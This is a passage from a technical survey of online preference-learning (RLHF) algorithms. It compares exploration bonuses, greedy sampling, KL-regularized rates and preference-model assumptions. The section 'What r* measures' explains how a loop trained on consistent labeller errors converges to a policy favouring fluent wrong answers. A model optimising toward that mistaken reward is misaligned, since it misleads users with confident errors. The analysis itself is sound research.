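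The XPO paper reports a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three rounds of large batches, β = 0.1 and a preference model in place of human labellers. XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, against 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. Both gains are smaller than the three or four points by which, according to the paper, win rates can differ between training runs with different random seeds. The experiment also departed from the theorem by drawing both responses from the current policy. The paper cautions that this kind of sampling can stop the algorithm from exploring, even when π_ref has good coverage.

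### How the choice of pair can defeat the bonus

Cen and colleagues' own algorithm, VPO, uses the bonus with any fixed calibration policy and draws both responses from the current policy. For linear rewards with d weights of norm at most C, they prove regret of

exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT), up to logarithms,

where κ is the largest ratio between the calibration policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is about 160,000. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with its square, about 2.6 × 10¹⁰. Their simulations with ten responses used β = 1, where the factor is about 20. Averaged over 50 runs, VPO did slightly worse than plain maximum likelihood for the first 100 rounds and better later.

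Li and Yan give an example in which VPO really is this slow, so the exponential is not just the result of a loose proof. There are three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0, and the reference policy picks each a third of the time. The calibration policy picks the best response more than half the time. With probability 4/9, neither draw in the first round is the best response, so its reward relative to the others remains unknown. The bonus then lowers the best response's probability, because it lowers the probability of whatever the calibration policy picks most often. The next policy picks the best response with probability at most exp(−r_max/β), where r_max is the largest reward the algorithm allows. Because both draws come from this policy, the best response may not be drawn for ½·exp(r_max/β) rounds. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds with a loss of at least ½ in each.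 This outcome has probability at least 16% for any positive bonus strength.

VPO fails here because its bonus rewards uncertainty about how the other two responses compare with the best one, but people keep comparing those two with each other. Drawing the second response from the calibration policy would fix this, and XPO does so with π_ref as the calibration policy.

Li and Yan then construct a case that is bad for this sampling too. The reference policy almost always gives a poor response with reward 0, and the two good responses have rewards r_max and r_max − 2. If r_max is 10, the good responses beat the poor one 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, so comparisons with the poor one give little information about which good response is better. If the reference policy gives the good responses rarely enough, then with probability at least 1/64 the learned policy stays at least 0.01 below the optimum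 for up to ½·exp(r_max) rounds. This is consistent with the XPO theorem, whose bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

Li and Yan's scheme replaces the fixed calibration policy with the current one. The bonus then measures how much a new policy might improve on the current policy, and people compare a response from the previous policy with one from the new policy. As the policies improve, both responses tend to be good, and the label resolves the uncertainty that matters for the next improvement. Li and Yan prove regret of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), so the number of comparisons grows like 1/ε^(2+β). The regret depends polynomially, not exponentially, on all the other parameters. The proof assumes a relationship between the reference policy and human preferences, and it covers a finite list of responses without prompts. At β = 0, the leading terms of the regret grow with the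 square of the number of responses, and a language model can produce far too many responses for such a bound to be useful.

### Counting what people have already compared

In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add the linear model's uncertainty, ‖φ‖_Σ⁻¹, to the fitted reward as a bonus. They prove regret of about d√T/γ, the same order as in the analysis of the enhancer. They also show that if each prompt-response pair has its own feature, the uncertainty reduces to 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times the pair appears in the data, so pairs that have never appeared get the largest bonus.

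This count doesn't record which other response was in each comparison. It treats every appearance as a separate measurement of a response's reward, but a comparison measures only the difference between two responses' rewards. In Zhu and colleagues' example with four responses, A, B, C and D, A and B each appear at least n − 1 times, yet the data contain little information about how B compares with C.

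Exact counts are also useless for a language model, because long responses almost never repeat. COPO, the practical algorithm, therefore estimates counts with a small network. Each time a prompt-response pair appears, the program draws a random vector of +1s and −1s, and the network learns to predict that vector from the language model's last hidden state. If a pair appears once, the best prediction is the vector itself, whose entries have an average square of 1. If it appears m times, the best prediction is the average of m independent vectors, whose entries have an average square of about 1/m. COPO uses the square root of the prediction's average square as the bonus. A new response with a hidden state similar to those of earlier responses will usually get a low bonus too.

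After three rounds, COPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of a Llama 3 model to 35.5, compared with 33.2 for Online DPO. For Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, COPO reached 26.9 and Online DPO 22.2. In the last round of COPO on Zephyr, responses became longer and the score fell slightly, from 27.2 to 26.9. Bai, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the bonus lengthened the responses, since a response can count as new just because it is longer.

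The experiments differ from the linear theorem in other ways. For each prompt, the program generates one new response, ranks it with two responses from a fixed dataset and keeps the best and the worst. If the new response ranks in the middle, the pair consists of the two dataset responses. COPO also resets the reference policy after every round, which gradually removes the KL penalty.

### When the reference policy supplies coverage

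Exploration is unnecessary if the data already contain the comparisons that matter. The coverage coefficient makes this precise. Suppose the first responses in the data come from a distribution μ¹ and the second from μ², and we want to know how well the data describe pairs drawn from policies π¹ and π². *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* defines

C = max over x, a¹, a² of [π¹(a¹|x) · π²(a²|x)] / [μ¹(a¹|x) · μ²(a²|x)].

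If C = 10, no pair is more than ten times as likely under the policies as under the data, so the average squared error of the fitted reward gap on the policies' pairs is at most ten times the average on the data. If some pair is possible under the policies but absent from the data, C is infinite and the error on the data gives no bound on the error on the policies' pairs.

If both responses in the data come from π_ref, and the pairs of interest have one response from π* and one from π_ref, the coefficient reduces to the largest value of π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x). This ratio is at most 1/π_ref(a|x), so if π_ref gives every good response a probability of at least 1/100, the coefficient is at most about 100, however small β is. The ratio is also at most exp(R/β), where R is the range of rewards, so a strong penalty (large β) guarantees coverage even if good responses are rare. The reference policy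 therefore provides poor coverage only when good responses are rare and β is small compared with R, as in Proposition 2.1.

The definition above compares probabilities response by response and ignores similarity between responses. With linear features, less coverage can be enough, because labels on one response also provide information about others that share its features. The coverage term C in Xiong and colleagues' hybrid theorem accounts for this. If there are a million responses but only ten features, the data may determine every reward gap without containing most of the responses.

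### How the KL penalty makes greedy sampling work

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses the limit on the ratio to design an algorithm with no bonus. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the optimal policy for the fitted reward and one from π_ref, then refits the reward by maximum likelihood.

The proof starts from the formula for the optimal policy, π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) = exp(r(x,a)/β)/Z(x). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the numerator lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z(x) is the average of that numerator over responses from π_ref, so it lies in the same range. Every policy that could be optimal therefore gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its probability under the reference policy. Without the KL penalty, no such limit exists, because the optimal policy may put all its probability on a response that the reference policy never gives.

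The suboptimality of the fitted policy is at most 1/β times an average squared error in the fitted reward. That average is over responses from a third policy, which is optimal for a mixture of the fitted and the true reward. People never see this policy's responses. But it too lies within a factor exp(1/β) of π_ref, so the proof can bound its error through the comparisons that people do make, at the price of such factors. An argument like the elliptical potential lemma then limits how often those comparisons can surprise the fitted reward. The resulting regret is of order

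exp(1/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ),

where d_E is a version of the eluder dimension for pairs of responses and N is the number of reward functions under consideration. The paper proves a bound of the same form when preferences don't follow from any reward function.

An offline version of the algorithm fits the reward once to a fixed dataset and returns the optimal policy for that reward. If both responses in each comparison come from π_ref, about (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · log(N/δ)/ε comparisons suffice. The algorithm can therefore learn without exploring if it has enough labels, but at β = 0.1 this bound is about 8 × 10¹⁰ · log(N/δ)/ε.

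### Why this doesn't contradict the lower bound

One theorem shows that greedy sampling is efficient, while Proposition 2.1 shows that Online DPO, which is also greedy, can fail for exponentially many rounds. The two results are compatible because the theorem's regret bound contains the factor exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy in this class can lose at most 2 in a round. Even with every other factor set to 1, the regret bound is therefore no tighter than this trivial limit for the first 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and the first 2.6 × 10²¹ rounds at β = 0.02. The 260 bad rounds in the two-response example are well within the latter period.

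The algorithms also differ in how they draw the second response, which online DPO takes from the current policy and greedy sampling takes from π_ref. This makes no difference in the two-response example, because the current policy is π_ref until the better response appears, so greedy sampling would take just as long to draw it. It matters when an algorithm wrongly makes a response unlikely that π_ref often gives. In Li and Yan's three-response example, a second draw from π_ref would be the best response a third of the time, however unlikely the current policy had made it.

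*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* leaves open whether its bound needs the factor exp(1/β). The two-response example also applies to greedy sampling if training stays at π_ref when the labels carry no information, and the regret there reaches the order of exp(1/(8β)). Some exponential dependence on 1/β is therefore unavoidable for this algorithm, though the exponent might be smaller than the one in the theorem.

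The paper's simulations use six responses, five features and β = 1, where the exponential factor is only 2.7, so they don't test the difficult range where that factor is large. Greedy sampling did about as well as the optimistic algorithms in these runs, with slightly higher regret towards the end.

### What each theorem counts as exploration

The claim that a loop learns efficiently "given exploration" depends on where the two responses come from.

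| Method | Source of the two responses | What the number of comparisons grows with, besides accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancer, linear rewards | Fitted policy and enhancer | d²/γ² |
| XPO | Current policy and π_ref | Coverability of the policy class |
| VPO, linear rewards | Current policy for both | d and exp(2C/β) |
| Count-based bonus, linear rewards | Not specified in the theorem | d²/γ² |
| Li and Yan's scheme | Previous policy and current policy | Powers of the number of responses |
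| Greedy sampling | Fitted policy and π_ref | Eluder dimension and exp(1/β) |

XPO explores by finding the exact minimum of a loss that includes the bonus. Greedy sampling instead relies on the randomness of the reference policy. This works quickly only if that policy gives good responses often enough or the penalty is strong.

Greedy sampling is the easiest of these methods to run on a real language model, because it needs only samples from two models and ordinary preference training. XPO and VPO add a term made of log-probabilities, which a language model already computes. Li and Yan's bonus has the same form when the current policy serves as the calibration policy, so it would be about as easy to add, although their theorem does not cover prompts. COPO also runs, using a coin-flip network to approximate the counts, but the enhancer runs only in heuristic versions.

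A method's theorem doesn't automatically apply when the method is run on a language model. Training finds approximate minima, and after limited training a network's probabilities need not stay within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy's, as an exact optimum's must. The XPO and COPO experiments also used sampling or bonuses that differ from those in the proofs. They are evidence that the bonuses may help in practice when β is near 0.1, training lasts three rounds and a model supplies the labels. They don't test how the number of comparisons grows as β shrinks, which is where the theorems differ most.

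## Faster rates under the KL penalty and the constants they hide

The bounds for the enhancer and for XPO grow as 1/ε², like bounds for learning without a KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues (2024) get their faster rate by using the KL term, which the older proofs do not use. The loss then grows with the square of the reward error instead of in proportion to it.

### How the penalty curves the objective

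Let Δ(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − r*(x,a) be the error in the fitted reward. For s between 0 and 1, let π_s be the optimal policy for the reward r* + sΔ, so π_0 is the best policy π* and π_1 is the learned policy π̂.

1. At s = 0 the suboptimality is zero. The value J has its maximum there, so a small step away changes J only to second order.
2. As s grows, the suboptimality rises at the rate (s/β) · Var(Δ), where the variance is over responses from π_s and then averaged over prompts. Only the variance matters, because an error that is the same for every response to a prompt doesn't change the policy.
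3. Adding this up from s = 0 to s = 1 gives J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ V/(2β), where V is the largest average variance along the way.
4. A variance is at most a mean squared error, and the labels make the mean squared error fall like 1/n. If that also holds for the responses of the policies π_s, the suboptimality falls like 1/(βn), and accuracy ε takes order 1/(βε) comparisons.

In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the fitted gap was off by 0.38 and the policy lost 0.022. With half that error it would lose 0.0046, about a fifth as much.

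Without a KL penalty, the loss shrinks only in proportion to the error. A learner that maximizes the fitted reward picks a single response. If its estimate of the gap between two responses' rewards can be off by 0.1, it may pick the worse response when the true gap is almost 0.1, losing that much reward. The typical error after n comparisons falls like 1/√n, so reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons.

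### Where the faster rate applies

The 1/(βε) rate is better than the 1/ε² rate only when ε < β. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, 1/ε² is 1,000,000 and 1/(βε) is 10,000, a factor of 100 smaller. At ε = 0.01 it is a factor of 10 smaller, and at ε = 0.1 the two rates are equal.

Zhao and colleagues (2024) also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. For any ε below 1/256, any β below 1/4 and any algorithm, there is a problem on which the algorithm needs at least order

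min( log N/(βε), log N/ε² )

samples. Here N is the covering number, the smallest number of functions that come within ε of every reward function in the class. The same bound holds whether the algorithm observes numerical rewards or comparisons.

A simple case shows where the two terms come from. Suppose the reference policy picks each of two responses half the time, and their rewards differ by α, but we don't know which one has the higher reward. Finding out takes on the order of 1/α² comparisons.

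- If α is much smaller than β, the policy stays close to half and half either way, and a wrong guess costs only about α²/(2β). Setting this equal to ε turns 1/α² into 1/(2βε).
- If α is much larger than β, a wrong guess puts almost all the probability on the worse response and costs about α. Setting this equal to ε turns 1/α² into 1/ε².

At β = 0.1, for example, getting the sign of a 0.014 reward gap wrong lowers the KL-regularized objective by about 0.001. A learner with a target accuracy of 0.001 can therefore leave smaller gaps unresolved. The factor log N arises when there are many such prompts. If the sign is unknown on each of K prompts, there are N = 2^K possible reward functions, so log N is proportional to K, and so is the number of comparisons, because each prompt needs its own.

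### Two-stage sampling

Step 4 above leaves the same gap that the greedy sampling proof had to close, because people never compare responses from the policies π_s. Zhao and colleagues (2024) close it with a coverage condition on the reference policy and an algorithm that retrains only once before its final fit.

1. Collect m comparisons of responses from π_ref, fit the reward and compute the optimal policy for it.
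2. Collect n further comparisons with this intermediate policy.
3. Refit the reward to all m + n comparisons and return its optimal policy.

The coverage condition applies to any two reward functions in the class, after removing any shift that is the same for every response to a prompt. Their squared difference on any one response must be at most D² times the average squared difference over the reference policy's responses. For linear rewards with d features, a well-chosen reference policy reduces D² to order d.

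The first stage only has to make the reward error smaller than β everywhere. Errors of that size change the exponent in exp(r/β) by at most 1. The policies in the proof then give each response at most e⁴ ≈ 55 times the probability that the intermediate policy gives it, and labels from the second stage control the error that matters. The theorem requires

m of order (D²/β²) · e^B · log(N/δ), and n of order (1/(βε)) · e^B · log(N/δ),

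where rewards lie between 0 and B.

The sample complexity depends additively on coverage because D² appears only in m. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, D²/β² and 1/(βε) are both 10,000. If D² multiplied 1/(βε), that term would be 1,000,000. Zhao and colleagues get a multiplicative dependence under a different condition, which limits the ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x), and they leave open whether an additive dependence is possible there.

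Two rounds of labelling are much easier to organize than the roughly 650 batches in the earlier example. But if the reference policy gives a good response with probability p, D² can be of order 1/p. In the example where Online DPO stalls, p is 1 in 268,000 at β = 0.01, so the first stage becomes very large.

### Logarithmic regret through optimism

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes the coverage condition. Its algorithm, KL-UCB, fits the reward by least squares, adds a bonus b_t(x,a) that grows with the uncertainty about the response, and then uses the optimal policy for the sum.

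With high probability, the fitted reward plus the bonus is at least the true reward for every response. All the errors then have the same sign, so the proof can replace the unsampled policies in step 3 with the current policy, whose responses the algorithm observes. The suboptimality in round t is therefore at most 4/β times the average of b_t² over that policy's responses.

Older proofs add up the bonuses themselves, and this one adds up their squares. If the bonus in round t were 1/√t, the bonuses over 10,000 rounds would add up to about 200 and their squares to about 10. In general the regret is of order

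(1/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ),

where d_E is a version of the eluder dimension and N is the number of reward functions. For linear rewards d_E itself grows like d · log T, so the regret grows somewhat faster than log T, though far more slowly than √T.

This theorem assumes that after each response the algorithm observes r*(x,a) plus random noise, so it does not cover comparisons. Zhao and colleagues explain that recent work on reasoning models often has such a reward, for example a check of whether an answer is correct. They say the results "can be readily extended" to preference feedback with known techniques, but they give no proof.

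### Other penalties and other preference models

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for comparisons, assuming the Bradley-Terry model and rewards between 0 and 1. Its algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and adds an uncertainty bonus to the fitted reward. The theorem counts only the current policy's suboptimality. Counting both would at most about double the sum, because the previous policy's loss was already counted in the round before.

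The theorem also covers penalties other than KL. An f-divergence between π and π_ref is the average of f(z) over responses from π_ref, where z = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(z) = z log z gives the usual KL penalty. The regret is still of order (1/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ), but with an extra constant equal to the largest value of 1/(z·f″(z)) over all responses and all policies the algorithm might use.

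- For the usual KL penalty the constant is 1.
- For forward KL, with f(z) = −log z, it is the largest ratio z, which can be very large if good responses are rare under π_ref.
- For KL plus a chi-squared term, with f(z) = z log z + (z − 1)², it is the largest value of 1/(1 + 2z). This is below 1 but close to 1 if some response becomes much rarer than under π_ref.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the last penalty gives a tighter bound than KL, and find smaller suboptimality in simulations with ten responses. These results don't mean the resulting model is better, because each penalty defines its own best policy. Adding a chi-squared term to KL at the same β also makes the penalty stronger, so part of the gain resembles what a larger β would bring.

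The bonus is hard to compute, so they also propose sampling each response in proportion to how sensitive its probability is to reward errors. They prove that this method's suboptimality falls as 1/T, but only in the limit of many rounds. The method did best in their simulations.

The squared-error argument also works without a reward function. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* represents two responses by d-dimensional feature vectors φ₁ and φ₂ and models the probability that the first wins as μ(φ₁ᵀΘφ₂), where μ can be the logistic function and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. The model allows cycles, where people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

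With cycles there may be no best response, so the target is an equilibrium policy that no other policy beats once the objective includes both policies' penalties. The loss of a policy is how far its value falls below ½ against its best opponent. Two facts make this loss quadratic in the error:

1. A policy playing against a copy of itself wins half the time under both the true and the fitted preferences. The first-order effect of an error therefore depends on how far the best opponent is from the policy.
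2. The penalty makes it costly for an opponent to move away. If the loss is X, the distance is at most of order √(X/β).

If E is the squared error, these give X ≤ c · (√(XE/β) + E) for some constant c, and solving for X gives a loss of order E/β. The proof works for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one whose curvature never falls below some positive number, so the fast rate isn't specific to KL.

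For greedy sampling in this model, the regret is of order d⁴(log T)²/(β·κ·C_min), where κ is the smallest slope of μ and C_min measures how well a known exploration policy covers the features. That policy supplies the second response in every round. C_min is at most 1/d, so d⁴/C_min is at least 10¹⁰ for d = 100. The paper gives the earlier bound for greedy sampling, which needs no coverage condition, as exp(9/β)(log T)², and the exponential factor is about 10³⁹ at β = 0.1. When β is close to zero, the new theorem's logarithmic bound is useless, but the theorem also guarantees regret of order √T.

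The same paper analyses an even simpler method, which explores for T₀ rounds and then keeps one policy. Exploration adds about T₀ to the regret, and each later round adds about 1/(βT₀), so the best choice of T₀ gives regret of order √(T/β). If the loss in each later round were proportional to the error, the same method would give a worse rate, of order T^(2/3).

### How a wide reward range magnifies errors

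The factor e^B in two-stage sampling comes from the slope of the logistic function, σ′, which also determines γ in the basic bound. Near a true gap u, converting a win probability into a reward gap multiplies a small error by

1/σ′(u) = 2 + e^u + e^(−u).

| True reward gap | Better response wins | Factor from preference error to reward error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 150 |
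| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 |

At a gap of 5, an error of 0.2 percentage points in the win probability shifts the estimated gap by about 0.3. At a gap of 10, an error of 0.001 percentage points shifts it by about 0.2.

Wu and colleagues assume rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their bound has no visible factor of this kind. KL-UCB avoids it by observing rewards directly. Large gaps are realistic when a prompt has one correct answer and labellers almost always recognize it. The fast rate in ε may then matter less than the factor in front of it.

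### Moving the comparison policy

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exponential factor with a polynomial one. As in Li and Yan's second example, the problem is that when the second response in a pair comes from a weak policy such as π_ref, the labels barely distinguish a mediocre first response from an excellent one.

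Their algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps the source of the second response fixed for an interval and then replaces it with a better policy.

1. Start with π_ref as the comparison policy.
2. For T rounds, draw one response from the current policy and one from the comparison policy. Fit the policy with a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the comparison policy.
3. Make the result, a random choice among the T policies, the new comparison policy.
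4. Repeat until there have been about R_max intervals, where R_max is the largest possible reward gap.

Within an interval, the proof bounds the loss in win rate, which avoids dividing by the slope. If the best response beats the comparison policy's response 99.99% of the time and the response found in the interval beats it 95% of the time, the new response may still be far from the best, but its reward is 2.9 higher than the comparison response's. Using it as the next comparison response therefore narrows the reward gap to the best response. Once the reward of the current policy's response exceeds the comparison response's by at most 1, the loss in reward is at most 20·R_max times the loss in win rate.

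The resulting bound is of order d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ)/ε², where |R| is the number of reward functions. This is a large improvement for very wide reward ranges, but not for moderate ones. At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, compared with 22,000 for the e^(R_max) factor in two-stage sampling and about 490 million for the enhancer's 1/γ². R_max⁷ falls below e^(R_max) only once R_max reaches about 21.5, where the worse response wins once in two billion comparisons.

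The theorem assumes both the Bradley-Terry model and that win probabilities are linear in known features of the pair. Chen and colleagues extend it beyond linear preferences using a more general complexity measure.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three rounds of labels from a reward model. On new prompts from the training distribution, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons, XPO 73.0% and iterative DPO 72.4%. Their length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1, respectively. The implementation leaves out one term of the bonus because computing it would require generating new responses during training, which was too slow.

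Chen and colleagues also ran iterative DPO with the second response drawn either from the current policy or from π_ref. After three rounds, the win rate against the initial model was 91.2% with the current policy and 89.4% with π_ref. According to the paper's text, drawing from the current policy also gave a much higher average reward, but the table reverses the third-round values. The two entries were probably swapped, since the main results list the higher value for ordinary iterative DPO. The result described in the text fits the argument about weak comparison policies, though none of the experiments vary the reward range.

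### A fast rate for the value is not a fast rate for reward

The SE-POPO bound grows like 1/ε² because it measures suboptimality in reward without the KL penalty. The 1/ε bounds measure suboptimality in J, and a policy that maximizes J can still earn less than the maximum reward. In the two-response example, the policy that maximizes J earns 0.881, while always giving the better response earns 1.

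How much reward it gives up depends on β. If the reference policy gives the best response with probability p, the optimal policy's expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most β · log(1/p). To guarantee a shortfall of at most ε, a developer can set β = ε/log(1/p). The fast rate then becomes

1/(βε) = log(1/p)/ε²,

which is the slow rate again. With p = 1/1000 and ε = 0.01, β has to be about 0.0014, and the formula gives 69,000, compared with 10,000 for 1/ε² itself. Any factor of exp(1/β), as in the bound for greedy sampling, would be about e^690.

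The fast rate therefore helps a developer who wants the policy that trades reward against closeness to π_ref at a given β, but not one who cares only about reward and uses the penalty to stabilize training.

### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the "temperature-zero regret" of greedy online RLHF stops growing. This regret is the sum, over rounds, of the difference in true reward between the best response to a prompt and the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. Unlike regret in J, it has no KL penalty, and it ignores the responses that labellers read, which still come from the randomized policy. A learner can rank the right response first while its probabilities for the others are still wrong, so the result doesn't conflict with logarithmic growth of regret in J.

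The theorem bounds the expected regret under these conditions:

- The true reward lies in the class, labels follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two responses, and the learner finds the exact maximum of the likelihood.
- The reward class is compact (roughly, finitely many functions approximate all of it to any given accuracy), and its functions are continuous.
- For every reward function in the class and almost every prompt, one response beats all others by at least a fixed margin.

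With a margin, a fitted reward that picks wrong responses must fit the labels worse by some minimum amount. The probability of such a mistake then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the expected losses have a finite sum. With a fixed dataset of comparisons between the reference policy's responses, on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons are enough.

The margin condition is restrictive because it applies to every function in the class. If two reward functions differ by less than half the margin everywhere, they have the same best response for almost every prompt. In a linear class whose weights can be any vector up to a given length, we can move from any function to any other in steps smaller than half the margin, so all of them would have the same best responses and there would be nothing to learn. The theorem is useful only if the class consists of separate pieces, such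 as a finite list of functions.

Kang notes that the class in the paper's simulation violates the condition because it includes a reward that ties all responses. The simulation used six responses. To get a true reward with a margin, Kang tried random problems until the 47th had a gap of at least 0.2 on every prompt. The temperature-zero regret per round fell to nearly zero well before round 100.

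The bound can also be extremely large. If rewards lie between −B and B, its constant for pairwise comparisons contains exp(8B/β), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ when B = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

### The theorems side by side

The table's last column concerns the label law, the probability of each comparison outcome given the prompt and the two responses. For direct rewards, it is the distribution of the observed reward given the prompt and the response. Rates are either the number of samples needed for accuracy ε or the regret over T rounds, and they omit logarithms of N.

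| Method | Feedback | Preference model | Exploration or coverage | Rate | Hidden constant | Label law fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancer | Comparisons | Bradley-Terry, linear rewards | Seeks uncertain pairs | 1/ε² | d²/γ² | Yes |
| XPO | Comparisons | Bradley-Terry | Bonus, coverability | 1/ε² | Exponential in reward range | Yes |
| Greedy sampling | Comparisons | Bradley-Terry or general | No bonus | log T | exp(1/β), eluder dimension | Yes |
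| Two-stage sampling | Rewards or comparisons | Bradley-Terry for comparisons | Coverage D² of π_ref | D²/β² + 1/(βε) | e^B for comparisons | Yes |
| KL-UCB | Rewards only | None | Bonus | log T | Eluder dimension/β | Yes |
| SE-POPO | Comparisons | Bradley-Terry, linear win probabilities | Bonus, moving comparison policy | 1/ε² in plain reward | d · R_max⁷ | Yes |
| Optimism with f-divergences | Comparisons | Bradley-Terry, rewards in [0,1] | Bonus | log T | Eluder dimension/β, constant for f | Yes |
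| Greedy sampling, bilinear model | Comparisons | Generalized bilinear | Exploration policy with C_min > 0 | (log T)² | d⁴/(β·κ·C_min) | Yes |
| Greedy sampling, top-ranked response | Comparisons | Bradley-Terry | Margin for every reward in the class | Bounded | exp(8B/β) | Yes |

The fast rates, like the slow ones, depend on a fixed label law, because their proofs pool labels in the same way. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption for their experiments by arguing that in real use the same evaluators, such as people, would give feedback in both training and evaluation, so the underlying preference model should not shift between the two.

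## The fixed preference model and the feedback it can absorb

To say that a true reward r* generates the labels is to make six claims at once. Different steps of the proofs use them, and any of them could fail in practice:

1. Preferences reduce to one number per response, so that a beats b with probability σ(r*(x,a) − r*(x,b)).
2. The fitted class contains r* (realizability).
3. Given the prompt and the two responses, each label is independent of the others.
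4. The label law is the same in every round.
5. The label law is the same whichever policy the developer deploys.
6. Prompts come from a fixed distribution.

### Where the proofs use each claim

The single number per response defines the loop's objective, because the value J is an average of r*. It also lets the proofs convert errors in win probabilities into errors in reward. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that reducing preferences to one number per response can fail even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose three labellers rank three answers X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. A randomly chosen labeller then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each with probability 2/3. No three numbers can reproduce this, because X would need a higher reward than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X.

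General-preference theorems drop this claim. They replace r* with P*(x,a,b), the probability that a beats b, and require only that P*(x,a,b) and P*(x,b,a) add up to one. This allows a wider range of preferences, and the target becomes an equilibrium policy, as in the bilinear model. The main theorem in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* is of this kind, but it still assumes that the labels in every round come from the same P* and that the fitted class contains P*.

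The likelihood lemma relies on realizability because the residuals (labels minus their predicted probabilities) average to zero only if some function in the class gives the right probabilities. Without realizability, the best fit depends on which pairs people compare, and the loop can make errors that more labels don't fix, as an example later in this section shows.

The proofs require only that each residual averages to zero given everything that came before it, which is slightly weaker than full independence. This can fail when one person gives many labels. Munos and colleagues' probabilities refer to a randomly chosen person, and if the first of the three labellers above gave all the labels, the data would show that person's ranking and no cycle. A formula from survey statistics gives the loss of precision in milder cases. If labels come in groups of k from the same person, and any two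 labels in a group have correlation ρ, then n labels estimate an average only as precisely as n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With k = 100 and ρ = 0.05, that is about a sixth of n. Adding labels without adding people eventually stops reducing the error.

The pooling step requires the label law to stay the same across both rounds and policies. These are separate requirements, since people's tastes might drift over a year in which the deployed policy never changes, or the label law might depend on the policy and return to its earlier form when the developer redeploys an earlier model. The definition of suboptimality also relies on the label law being the same for every policy, because J(π*) − J(π_t) uses one r* to score both policies, although nobody has deployed π*. If deploying π* would change what people prefer, regret would measure the distance to a value that no policy can obtain. Proofs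 that drop either assumption have to limit how the label law changes in some other way.

A fixed prompt distribution lets the proofs extend guarantees from the prompts in the data to the average over future prompts. The argument that new comparisons can't keep revealing large errors in the model's predictions doesn't need this assumption, because the eluder dimension in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* is the worst case over all prompt sequences. If prompts change, the loop can still learn about the ones that arrive, but the final policy has no guarantee on prompts unlike those in the data. This matters in conversations, where the policy's responses become part of later prompts.

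### What r* measures

Xiong and colleagues call r* the ground-truth reward, but in the proofs it is just the function that reproduces the labellers' choices, whether or not those choices are good.

If labellers prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plain correct one 73% of the time, in every round and under every policy, all six claims can hold while r* gives the wrong answer the higher reward. With the reference policy and β of the two-response example, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer 88% of the time. The theorems guarantee that the loop approaches this policy as comparisons accumulate. Fresh labels can correct a mistake in the reward model when labellers' choices contradict it, but they can't correct a mistake that labellers make consistently, because that mistake is part of r*.

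Even when nobody is fooled, the policy with the highest average reward need not be the one that people prefer most often, because rewards in the Bradley-Terry model are log-odds. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. Suppose a policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Giving the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third earns an average reward of 0.73, while always giving the third earns 0.69. Yet the third response wins 50.5% of comparisons against that mixture. These preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The two criteria disagree because the policy is restricted, and they point out that a strong KL penalty can have a similar effect.

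### Data that depend on the deployed model

Even if r* never changes, the data do, because each new policy produces new responses for people to compare. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that change the data they are later retrained on. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

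Write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z;θ) for that model's loss on a data point z. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data it induces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z;θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it minimizes this risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it induces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

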